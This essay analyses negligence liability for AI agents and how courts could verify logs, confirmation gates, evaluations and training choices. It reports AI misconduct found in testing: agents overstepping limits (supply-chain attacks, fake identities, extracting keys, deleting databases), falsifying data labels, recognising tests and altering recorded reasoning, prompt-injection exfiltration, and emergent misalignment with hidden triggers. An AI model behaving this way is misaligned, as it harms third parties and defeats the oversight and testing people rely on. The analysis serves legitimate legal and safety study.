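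Published benchmarks for logging are starting to appear, mostly as drafts. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that the article does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft does require tamper-evident records, but a deployer could follow it and still lack the fact that decides a case, because its list of minimum contents leaves out details such as an email's recipient. OWASP's guidance recommends logging such details.

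#### A precaution that verifies others

Logging is itself a precaution, because someone watching a log can stop an agent before it does more damage. Courts also use logs to verify other precautions, since without records a court can only infer that any precaution, even a spending cap, was in place.

Ordinary negligence law encourages precautions that prevent harm, but not those that only provide evidence. Suppose a deployer keeps no logs and its agent deletes a customer's files in nine seconds. A log would not have saved the files, so the failure to keep one did not cause the loss, even if it makes everything else impossible to prove. The company may even be better off without a log, since the plaintiff could have used it as evidence. Companies do have some reason to keep records, though. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, advises them to document their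 risk controls because jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as a sign of inadequate safeguards.

A court can easily establish that a log exists, but whether the log is complete is harder to establish. The court can readily verify logging when an independent record covers the same actions and there is a benchmark for what the log should contain. If only the defendant's software writes to the log, the court can verify logging only in part.

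### The Reasonable Agent Standard

If courts can check software features more easily than they can judge a model's quality, one option is to define reasonable care by those features. In *Acting with AI* (June 2026), Yao proposed doing this with a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for developers.

One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had authorised the goal but had never seen this way of reaching it. Yao analyses such cases with the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of shared activity, in which people who act together have plans that fit together and adjust to each other. Agents do not share plans in this full sense, Yao argues, but developers can build software that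 enforces some of the same discipline. The Standard has four architectural commitments:

- **Constraint verification gates.** The agent must describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions are those that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences.
- **Epistemic transparency.** When a person might rely on the agent's advice, the interface must display its sources and how uncertain it is.
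- **Runtime grounding.** During long or sensitive tasks, the system must periodically check that the agent is still pursuing what the user asked for. Permissions that expire and limits on the number of tool calls would count.
- **Forensic logging.** Whoever controls the logging must preserve tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions.

Yao says a court can verify these features by examining the agent's code, logs and interface, without judging whether a model's outputs were reasonable. A user who knowingly switches the agent to an autonomous mode may share the blame, but a general waiver would not excuse the developer from putting limits on legally consequential acts. If logs are missing or self-serving, Yao would let the court treat that as evidence of a defective design. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, similarly use a system's observable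 safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care.

The proposal would make it much easier to tell whether a developer took a precaution. In the Davos case, a court could see from the software that there was no gate before a $31,000 commitment. The proposal would also give courts a benchmark in an area that has few. But Yao has not tested it on judicial outcomes. Yao also acknowledges that users may get used to the gates and that the party facing liability controls the logs.

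### What could pass through a compliant agent

An agent with all four features could still make a forbidden disclosure in a task that Hossain and colleagues describe. A user asks the agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The description is accurate, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the user approves. The agent sends the raw data, which the user had forbidden, and the log records this accurately.

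A good version of runtime grounding might catch this. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where the contents of each file came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when it could block actions, it cut the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. A cruder monitor might only check whether sending a file to the auditor fits the task of sending something to the auditor. Both would count as grounding mechanisms on a list of features. Yao asks for grounding proportionate to the risk, but deciding what is proportionate requires the kind of judgment that the Standard was supposed to spare the court.

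The same difficulty arises within a single product. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated check with synthetic examples. After Anthropic improved the check, its miss rate on those examples fell from 12% to 7%. Someone inspecting the product only to see whether it had an automated check would have found one both before and after the improvement.

Harm can also come from the model itself. Suppose two developers sell agents with identical gates, displays, grounding checks and logs. One model proposes a destructive command once in 10,000 tasks, and the other, which its developer tested less, does so ten times as often. If the other safeguards miss these commands and approvers refuse 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, then over 100,000 tasks about 9 destructive commands would run with the better model and 86 with the worse one. Both developers would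 meet a standard that requires only the four features, and the less careful one would have saved money on testing. The Standard therefore works better as a minimum than as a full definition of reasonable care.

### Blaming the approver

A standard built around confirmation gates also makes it easy to blame the person who approves the agent's actions. Nanda Min Htin, an AI governance lawyer, warns in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the person in the loop can become a "liability sponge". His main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, was charged with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the family. Htin argues that people are bad at passively watching a machine that is nearly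 always right, so a rule that requires this gives them a task they are likely to fail.

In a civil suit, the employee who clicked "approve" will rarely pay the damages, because an employer is generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work. The approval is more likely to shift blame from the developer to the deployer, since the developer can argue that the deployer approved the action before the agent took it. If the approver is also the injured user, her own carelessness may reduce the damages she recovers.

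Htin responds to the problem by putting duties on the companies that designed the review. A deployer would be negligent if it assigned someone to oversee an AI system without designing the job around human limits, for instance by slowing the decision down or training the person on how the system fails. A developer would have to show that people could realistically oversee its product. After an unexplained harm, the court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could document that it had followed a recognised risk management standard.

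The Hand formula depends partly on how much a precaution would have reduced the risk, so Htin goes too far in thinking that the breach would be "mathematically evident" if a deployer skipped cheap design steps and serious harm followed. Experiments can now supply estimates of that reduction. In Hossain and colleagues' study, moving from a short description to the best interface cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 24.2%, and a deployer's records would show which kind of screen its employees had. The records would also show how many requests each employee had to handle, so the log of 600 approvals in a shift could be evidence against the company that set the workload.

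## Evaluations: the report and the depth of testing behind it

Two agents can have the same gates and logs even though one's underlying model attempts destructive commands far more often. Developers look for such differences by running evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's behaviour, and they usually publish results when they release the model. A court can readily verify that a developer ran a named test and reported the result, but it will find it much harder to establish how thoroughly the testers looked for failures. Evaluation therefore needs two grades, one for the report and one for the depth of the testing.

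OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a useful example because much about its testing is public. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, covers the company's own tests and those of outside evaluators.

### Capability and propensity

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when asked, whereas propensity testing measures what it tends to do. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. That classification does not show how often Astra would attack a system without being asked, so OpenAI tested for that separately.

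In the Hand formula, capability results mostly inform L, the size of the loss an agent could cause, while propensity results inform P, the probability that it causes one. The dispute in the PocketOS case would be about how often Claude deletes databases unasked and what Anthropic knew about that, since it is clear without testing that a coding agent can delete one.

Capability results are usually easier to check than propensity results. Many cybersecurity tests hide a string of text, called a flag, inside a computer system, and the model passes if it produces the string. A propensity result often depends on someone's judgment about whether an action was out of bounds. In one test, OpenAI counted how often Astra tried to contact other agents and reported that the model "arguably" did so in 0.2% of cases.

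A capability test can also produce evidence of propensity if someone reads the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models from the main developers. In July 2026 it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which a table of scores alone would not have revealed.

### What depth consists of

The depth of propensity testing has at least five parts, and each leaves different evidence.

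| Part of depth | What records could show | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scenarios | Which situations the testers tried | Whether these cover how customers use the agent |
| Number of runs | How often they tried each one | How many runs were enough |
| Realism | What the test environment contained | Whether it resembled real use |
| Effort to draw the behaviour out | Prompts, settings and computing budgets | What a more determined tester would have found |
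| Follow-up of odd results | Transcripts, messages and later tests | Whether anyone understood the result and acted on it |

One of OpenAI's own tests shows how much the effort put into testing can matter. OpenAI chose very difficult hacking problems and planted a second flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. A model that kept failing at the real problem would have more to gain from attacking that system instead. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted systems 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. If the problems had been easy, Sol would have had less to gain from cheating, and a scorecard might have shown a reassuring result for a model with a strong tendency to break the rules.

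It is harder for outsiders to see whether a tester followed up on what it found. In 2026, AISI compared two simulated computer networks that it uses for testing, using seven models and 122 runs. During this routine work, it discovered that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people will install. A less careful tester could have recorded only which models solved the challenges, and an outsider reading its accurate report would have had no reason to suspect an omission.

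### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose a developer gives a model 300 chances to delete files without permission, and it never does. Write p for the model's true failure rate and n for the number of independent runs. The probability that every run is clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. At any higher rate, the developer would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the bound is approximately

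p = 3/n.

For 300 runs, that is 1%. The table shows how many failures a day could still occur after different numbers of clean runs if customers use the agent 100,000 times a day in similar situations.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

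The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 300 clean runs the true rate might be zero, so a plaintiff could not tell the jury that the developer had released an agent that fails 1,000 times a day. She could say that the developer's testing had not ruled out that many failures, and ask why the developer stopped at 300 runs.

Rare failures show up when testers run enough trials. Apollo Research, the AI safety company that also tested Anthropic's automated check, gave Astra a simulated research task in which the model could falsify data labels. Astra falsified them in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 300 runs would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsification. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so a much smaller test was enough to expose its problem.

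#### Repeating the same scenario

A test with many runs can still cover few situations. Suppose a developer invents 30 scenarios and runs each one 1,000 times without a failure. If the model fails consistently in some kinds of situation and never in others, the extra 999 runs of each scenario add almost nothing, and the developer has effectively tested 30 situations. Applying the formula to all 30,000 runs would give a bound of 1 in 10,000, but the bound from 30 situations is about 1 in 10, and even that assumes the developer picked them at random from everything customers do.

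Apollo's work on Astra illustrates the same limit. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of false labels, but only for that task with that explanation. The bound can't be used to estimate how often Astra would delete a customer's files.

#### Proving that more testing would have helped

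The arithmetic also helps a plaintiff prove causation. Suppose a model's true rate of unauthorised deletion is 1 in 1,000 runs, and the developer released it after 300 clean runs. A further 2,700 runs would have had a 93% chance of producing at least one unauthorised deletion, so the plaintiff could prove that more testing would probably have found the failure.

She would still need to prove that finding it would have prevented her loss. The developer might have dismissed one deletion in 3,000 runs as a curiosity, or tried a fix that didn't work. If discovery had a 50% chance of leading to an effective fix, the chance that more testing would have saved her files is 93% of 50%, or about 47%, so she would narrowly lose under the ordinary rule.

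### When models recognise tests

The 3/n bound assumes that test runs resemble ordinary use. That assumption fails if the model detects a test and behaves differently. Researchers call this detection *evaluation awareness* and usually measure it by searching the model's recorded reasoning for remarks about being tested. OpenAI also uses a broader term, *metagaming*, for reasoning about oversight or grading that lies outside the scenario.

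Models now often recognise that they are being tested. Apollo found remarks about being evaluated in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting. The earlier GPT-5.5 made such remarks in 27.7% of samples at the same high setting. Because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had so little time to test it, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of whether it was aligned, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developers intend. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

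A simple adjustment shows how this weakens a clean result. Let a be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, and suppose that it always behaves well in those runs. Only the other runs are informative, so the bound becomes

3 / (n × (1 − a)).

If the model recognises 50.6% of tests as tests, 30,000 clean runs establish an upper bound on its failure rate in use of about 1 in 4,900, rather than 1 in 10,000. If it recognised every test, no number of clean runs would establish anything about its behaviour in use.

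Even the adjusted bound is probably too favourable to the developer. The runs in which the model did not recognise the test may be the ones that tempted it least to misbehave. The measurement also misses cases where the model recognises a test but does not write this down. When instructed to alter their recorded reasoning, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases with reasoning of moderate length and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra's recorded reasoning might therefore be a poor guide to how often it recognises a test.

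#### Testing on past work

OpenAI tried to make one of its tests more realistic by building it from 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to agents. It kept each conversation up to a certain point and had Astra continue from there, while another AI model simulated the responses of the software tools. OpenAI then showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated continuations and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time. A judge that could not tell them apart would have done so about half the time.

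A monitoring system flagged 34 serious cases in Astra's continuations, or 0.063% of tasks, and 73 in GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI defined serious cases as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

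A figure like 0.063% is much closer to the probability used in the Hand formula than a pass mark on a deliberately difficult test is. At 100,000 similar tasks a day, that rate would mean about 63 flagged actions a day. But Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' work differs from its customers', so it treats the result mainly as evidence about risk inside the company.

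### The UK institute's test of GPT-6 Astra

Before Astra's release, AISI tested for a more dangerous tendency by checking whether the model would attack targets outside an assigned exercise. It based the test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. AISI gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity challenge in a setting where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated every response from the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers, separate filters that OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity.

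Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. According to Financial Express, GPT-5.5 was given a smaller set of tests, so its zero is weaker evidence than a zero from the full set would have been.

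These results look very different from those of OpenAI's test with the planted flags, in which Astra never attacked the forbidden systems. In both tests, Astra worked on difficult hacking problems and had access to a target outside its assignment. A jury that saw only OpenAI's test might conclude that Astra respects the limits of its task. OpenAI warned against that conclusion and published some of AISI's findings in the same system card, but a less forthcoming developer could have published only its own result.

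In the system card, OpenAI reports that AISI observed the behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. It is unclear why the 12.0% figure is so much lower than 29.2%. The two may come from different sets of runs or count different behaviour, and a court would need AISI's records to find out. Without them, each side's lawyer would quote the figure that helped their client, 29.2% for the plaintiff and 0.4% for OpenAI.

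The lawyers could also disagree about what counted as unsanctioned. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. OpenAI could argue that the reply gave Astra some discretion. The plaintiff could answer that an instruction to use its best judgment was not meant to authorise an attack on a third party's software.

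Test recognition could make this result too high. If Astra attacked only when it correctly recognized that the targets were simulated, the result would be weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. AISI regards this as the main limitation of its test, but notes that in earlier incidents other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside the limits set for them. A model that makes that mistake could do real damage while apparently treating the situation as a test.

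The most useful fact for a plaintiff may be that OpenAI published AISI's counts on the day it released Astra, so it could not later claim that the tendency was unknown. OpenAI could still argue that it had responded reasonably, because AISI's test switched off classifiers that are part of OpenAI's standard safeguards and would normally protect a customer's agent.

### Two grades for the same work

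A court can readily verify the published report when a rule specifies which evaluations the developer should have run. OpenAI's own procedure sets such a rule for some of its testing by requiring an alignment evaluation before employees can use Astra-class models as coding agents. A court could check whether the evaluation took place before that use began. Without such a rule, a court can only partly verify the report, however complete it is.

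A lawyer should still make sure she has the right version of the Astra card, because OpenAI revised it several times after publishing it on 3 September 2026. On 9 September it expanded the warning that a test with no observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and removed a chart comparing models. On 22 September it corrected health results that a configuration error had distorted. A log at the top of the card lists these changes. A deployer who relied on the first version would need a saved copy to prove exactly what it had read.

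The depth of testing gets lower grades, which vary by part. A court can use run logs to establish how many times the developer tested a scenario, but no accepted standard specifies how many runs are enough, so the number of runs is partly verified. The range of scenarios is also partly verified if the developer kept a full list. Realism is partly verified if the developer measured it, as OpenAI did with its judge model, and otherwise inferred only. Effort and follow-up are usually inferred only, because a court has to rely on the testers' own description of how hard they tried and how they interpreted strange results. Outside auditors or evaluators embedded in the company could supply better evidence.

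A developer can exploit this difference. Suppose it spends $50,000 on a stock set of tests and publishes the results in an attractive report. If it spent another $500,000 on new scenarios and on people to investigate unexpected behaviour, the published report might look much the same. A court could easily credit it for the first $50,000, but the other $500,000 would help its defence only if it could prove what the money had bought.

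### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The dispute over GPT-4o's testing in *Raine* is largely about these two grades. The complaint, filed in California Superior Court on 26 August 2025, alleges that OpenAI cut testing from months to one week. In its answer, OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly and cites its public scorecard.

The case remains pending, and similar suits have multiplied. A California suit over the killing of Suzanne Adams, whose son had used ChatGPT, has been consolidated with a dozen other cases against OpenAI, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The article does not list the other cases, which may include *Raine*. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a separate suit by the son's estate. That ruling concerned whether the state and federal cases could proceed together, not whether OpenAI had tested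 enough.

*Did OpenAI take the precaution?* The scorecard is OpenAI's best evidence, and it is good evidence that the company ran the tests listed there. The parties disagree least about this question, since the complaint's allegation of rushed testing implies that some testing took place.

*How much testing did it do, and how well?* The alleged compression is directly relevant here, but calendar time is a crude measure of depth. Apollo reported running a single task 30,000 times on Astra during a three-day testing period, so a week is long enough for a very large number of automated runs. A short schedule is more likely to limit the design of new scenarios and the investigation of odd results. Apollo cited its limited time as a reason to conclude little from Astra's low rates of misbehaviour. To show that the shorter schedule mattered, the estate would need the original test plan, the tests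 that OpenAI dropped or shortened, and any complaints from the people running them. OpenAI would need much the same records to show that its testing was thorough.

*How much testing was due?* If OpenAI had a written plan for months of evaluation, the estate could use it as a benchmark that predates the harm. The plan would show what the company's own specialists considered appropriate before they were under pressure to meet a release date. It would not be conclusive, because companies may plan more testing than reasonable care requires and may find faster ways to do the same work. OpenAI's claim that the model passed also depends on the pass mark. If OpenAI chose the tests and set the pass mark itself, the jury would need some reason to think a reasonably careful developer would have accepted them.

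The estate would have to be careful about using OpenAI's later practice because, as in *Blyth*, the court would ask what OpenAI could have known when it released GPT-4o in 2024. By 2026 the company was testing its models in long simulated conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance, which OpenAI says can expose problems that appear only over extended exchanges. The estate would need evidence that this kind of testing was already practical at GPT-4o's release, such as an internal proposal for it or a similar test at another company.

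Neither the shortened schedule nor the scorecard shows whether more testing would have prevented the harm. The estate would have to show that the missing weeks of testing would probably have exposed the behaviour it blames for the death, and that OpenAI would then have delayed the release or changed the model. An internal warning that OpenAI overrode would be powerful evidence of breach, but it could weaken the estate's case on causation. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that managers who released the model despite one warning would also have released it despite a second warning from a longer test.

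## Training choices, robustness work and internal research

An agent's behaviour depends heavily on how the developer trains the model, hardens it against unusual or hostile inputs, and looks for kinds of failure that nobody has yet described. Evaluation reports barely cover this work. It produces plenty of records, but a court can seldom use them to answer the questions it has to ask about a precaution.

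### Training choices

A developer first trains a language model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. The developer then trains the model further, either on example answers (*fine-tuning*) or by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that score well (*reinforcement learning*). The developer chooses the data, designs the scoring, and decides which behaviour to penalise and when to stop.

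If a developer rewards a coding agent only for finishing its tasks, an agent that deletes a database to get past an error may score as well as one that stops and asks, so training could reinforce the deletion. The developer could penalize destructive commands, but if the penalty is too large, the agent may refuse to delete even temporary files that users want gone.

If the rental firms in the PocketOS case alleged that Anthropic should have used such a penalty, the scoring code would probably show whether one existed. But a missing penalty would not prove that the company had ignored the problem, because it could have discouraged deletion through its example answers, its instructions to human raters or its mix of practice tasks. Training a model involves thousands of such small decisions, and the court might have to review many of them to find out whether the company had done anything about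 destructive commands.

A court would find it even harder to judge how much the company had done. A penalty of five points is severe if finishing a task earns one point and trivial if it earns a hundred. If the agent never tried a destructive command during training, the penalty was never applied and had no effect.

Even a complete reading of the training data might not reveal where a behaviour came from. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) started with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. They had it write sequences of numbers, removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. The copy gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as copies trained on numbers from well-behaved models. The effect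 generally appeared only when the two models had the same starting point. An expert looking for the cause would therefore need to know what each dataset contained and which model wrote it.

No industry custom establishes which penalty or data to use in training, or when to stop. Developers treat much of this as a trade secret, so an outside expert may not know what a developer's competitors do. A court can only infer most training choices. It can partly verify an explicit penalty or a decision to exclude a named dataset, because a single record may be enough to show whether the developer made that choice.

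### A narrow change with broad effects

Experts can agree on what a developer did in training and still disagree about what it caused. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give violent or illegal advice and to claim that AI should enslave humans in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. The rate for GPT-4.1, a later model, was about 50%. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

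The same team trained other models for comparison. A model trained on secure code did not develop the broad misbehaviour. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. An expert who looked only at the code in the two insecure datasets would have found no difference between them.

If a developer trained an agent on a large collection of code, some of it insecure, and the agent later deleted a customer's records, the plaintiff's expert would cite these results. The defence expert could reply that the experiment used only insecure code, whereas the developer's collection was mostly sound. The defence could also cite *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which reports that the effect is sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data and may partly reflect how researchers measure it. Domingues, Akhtar and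 colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that measured rates depend on the questions, the AI model that judges the answers and the cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned. Their benchmark covers eight behaviours, including deception and dangerous advice, but does not test whether an agent deletes files.

The experts could also disagree about why the effect occurs, and each explanation suggests a different untaken precaution. Domingues and colleagues describe three accounts:

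- **A hidden persona.** Fine-tuning strengthens a pattern of bad character that the model already contains. The developer should then have suppressed the pattern during training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), doing so cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%.
- **Implied intent.** The model learns from what the examples suggest about the motives of whoever is answering. The developer should then have rewritten the requests around the insecure code, as in the classroom version.
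- **The training process.** The way training proceeds favours broad changes over narrow ones. The developer should then have trained differently, but nobody has an obvious fix. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules without finding one that taught the narrow task as well and left the model better behaved. Betley and colleagues also concluded that stopping early is not a simple remedy.

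Each account is based on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test them properly against each other. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) casts doubt on whether the existing explanations hold beyond the datasets they were drawn from. A plaintiff who has to name one precaution would be choosing between theories when specialists have not settled which is right.

She could avoid the dispute about mechanism if someone had trained both versions of the model. In the GPT-4o experiment, the failure rate was 20% for the model trained on insecure code (p) and close to zero for the one trained on secure code (q). The causation formula, (p − q) / p, therefore gives nearly 100% without any theory of why the two models differ.

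### The missing alternative model

In a real lawsuit, there is usually no second model to compare with the one the developer trained. An expert can test a spending cap by reinstalling the old settings, but if the developer never trained a model with a penalty for destructive commands, someone would have to train one to find out how often it would have deleted files.

One retraining would not be enough, because chance affects the outcome of training. Betley, Tan and colleagues' 2025 post *Emergent Misalignment*, which announced the insecure-code result, averaged results over ten training runs for the insecure version and six for each comparison. Few plaintiffs could pay to train a leading model from scratch once, let alone ten times. Repeating only the last stage would cost much less, but it would require a saved copy of the model from just before that stage, which probably only the developer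 has.

Her expert could experiment on a smaller public model instead. The defence would answer that results on one model may not carry over to another, and could point out that emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models and most common in GPT-4.1.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) makes retraining look more practical. The study used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to do the work of human researchers. For each of ten known failures, including deception and obeying instructions hidden in documents, five agents searched for ways to retrain a small public model. The agents proposed a method, trained the model, received a score and tried again for up to 48 hours. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on a single chip.

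The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The leading method for each failure also did better than the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers on seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for each one. The 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so the comparison does not show that the agents are better at research.

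The study's measure of success happens to be very close to what a court needs. It reports the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that a method closes. If the score is the share of good answers, the original model scores 1 − p and the retrained model scores 1 − q, so the share of the gap closed is

((1 − q) − (1 − p)) / (1 − (1 − p)) = (p − q) / p.

The same causation formula applies here, so a plaintiff would need a method that closed more than half the gap. In two runs on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, the full system closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap. On those figures, the retraining would have been a real improvement, but the plaintiff would still lose under the ordinary rule of causation.

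#### What a retraining experiment would prove

A good result would be useful evidence that a safer model was possible. It could also help a court apply the Hand formula, because the experiment measures both the reduction in failures and some of the burden of the precaution. A developer would struggle to argue that a fix was impractical if an expert had reproduced it in half an hour without making the model noticeably worse at mathematics or at following instructions.

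The result would not prove that the developer should have found the fix before release. As in *Blyth*, the court would judge the developer by what it could have known then, and the plaintiff's expert might be using research agents that did not exist at the time. The benchmarks also only approximate real use. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They checked the models' abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so an agent that passed those checks could still have become worse at managing databases.

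The agents' best score for each failure was partly luck, because it was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. A plaintiff's expert could likewise retrain a model 150 times and show the jury only the best result, while the defence expert could show that some other method achieved nothing. A judge should ask each side for every run. The judge should also require each expert to write down the method before seeing its score, as the agents in the study did.

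In the study's one test on a commercial model, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The test shows that a developer can compare variants of a production model if it has kept earlier versions. The jury would still have to decide whether a higher score would have saved this plaintiff's data.

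Courts may not insist on such precise evidence. Ramakrishnan discusses *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, the jury may find that the negligence caused it. Under that rule, a plaintiff's case could reach the jury even if the omitted training change would have prevented only 30% of failures. But she must first prove that omitting the change was negligent, and obscure training records make that difficult too.

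### Robustness work

A robust model behaves well even when inputs are unusual or hostile. An agent that handles invoices might receive a malformed file, a customer's message in two languages, or a supplier's note containing hidden instructions to send money elsewhere. Developers improve robustness by collecting or inventing difficult inputs, training the model to respond properly, and looking for new inputs that it still handles badly.

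Training records can show that a developer did some of this work, and perhaps which attacks it used. They can't easily show how well it did the work, because attackers can phrase the same request in endless ways. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Chen and colleagues scored each method against three forms of jailbreak: a string of text added to the request, a role-play and a reworded request. They found that improving a model against just one benchmark did not produce general gains. A developer that trained only against role-play could truthfully tell a jury that it had trained its model to resist jailbreaks, even if the model remained vulnerable to the other two forms.

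A good score may even conceal the problem. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can produce a model that misbehaves only when the user's message contains a particular trigger, such as a single word. Some attempts to remove emergent misalignment have also left models that pass standard tests but misbehave in certain contexts. An expert would have to guess the trigger to tell a robust model from one with a hidden trigger.

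It is also unclear how much robustness work a developer must do, because attackers keep changing their methods and a defence that was adequate in January may be inadequate by June. Attackers also complicate causation. If a developer failed to train against role-play and an attacker used role-play to steal a customer's files, the developer could argue that the attacker would otherwise have tried something else. If the attacker had a 60% chance of succeeding another way, the training would have had only a 40% chance of preventing the theft.

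A court can partly verify that a developer trained a model against a named set of attacks if the developer kept the attacks and a record of when it used them. It can only infer whether a developer's general claim of having made the model robust is true.

### Research into unknown failures

Robustness work starts from a problem that someone can describe, but internal research also includes looking for unknown problems, such as emergent misalignment before 2025. Researchers might vary the training data and watch for surprising effects, study a model's internal activity, or read thousands of transcripts looking for anything odd.

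Most of this work finds nothing, and a careful search that finds nothing can be hard to distinguish from no search. Suppose a year of diligent research has a 20% chance of discovering a particular failure. A company that did this research would still miss the failure 80% of the time, while a company that did none would always miss it. If a jury initially thought the defendant was equally likely to have done the research or none, learning that it missed the failure should raise the probability that it did none only from 50% to about 56%.

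Payroll records and project notes might show that researchers were at work, but not whether they pursued promising ideas or gave up too soon. The Hand formula offers little help in deciding how much research a developer should have done, because nobody can estimate the probability or severity of a failure that nobody has thought of. Causation is at least as hard to prove as it is for extra testing. If more research would have had a 20% chance of discovering the failure, the plaintiff would lose even if a fix were certain to follow.

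Automated researchers do not solve this problem. The agents in the August study improved their methods by trying to raise a score, and no benchmark exists to score work on unknown failures. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict new failures from those in earlier generations, but only as future work. For now, a court can only infer whether a company researched unknown failures, unless the company kept dated records of what it looked for and how.

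### Headcount, computing power, papers and spending

Because this work is hard to assess, lawyers on both sides are likely to rely on what is easy to count. A court may be able to verify those numbers exactly and still learn little about how carefully the developer did the work.

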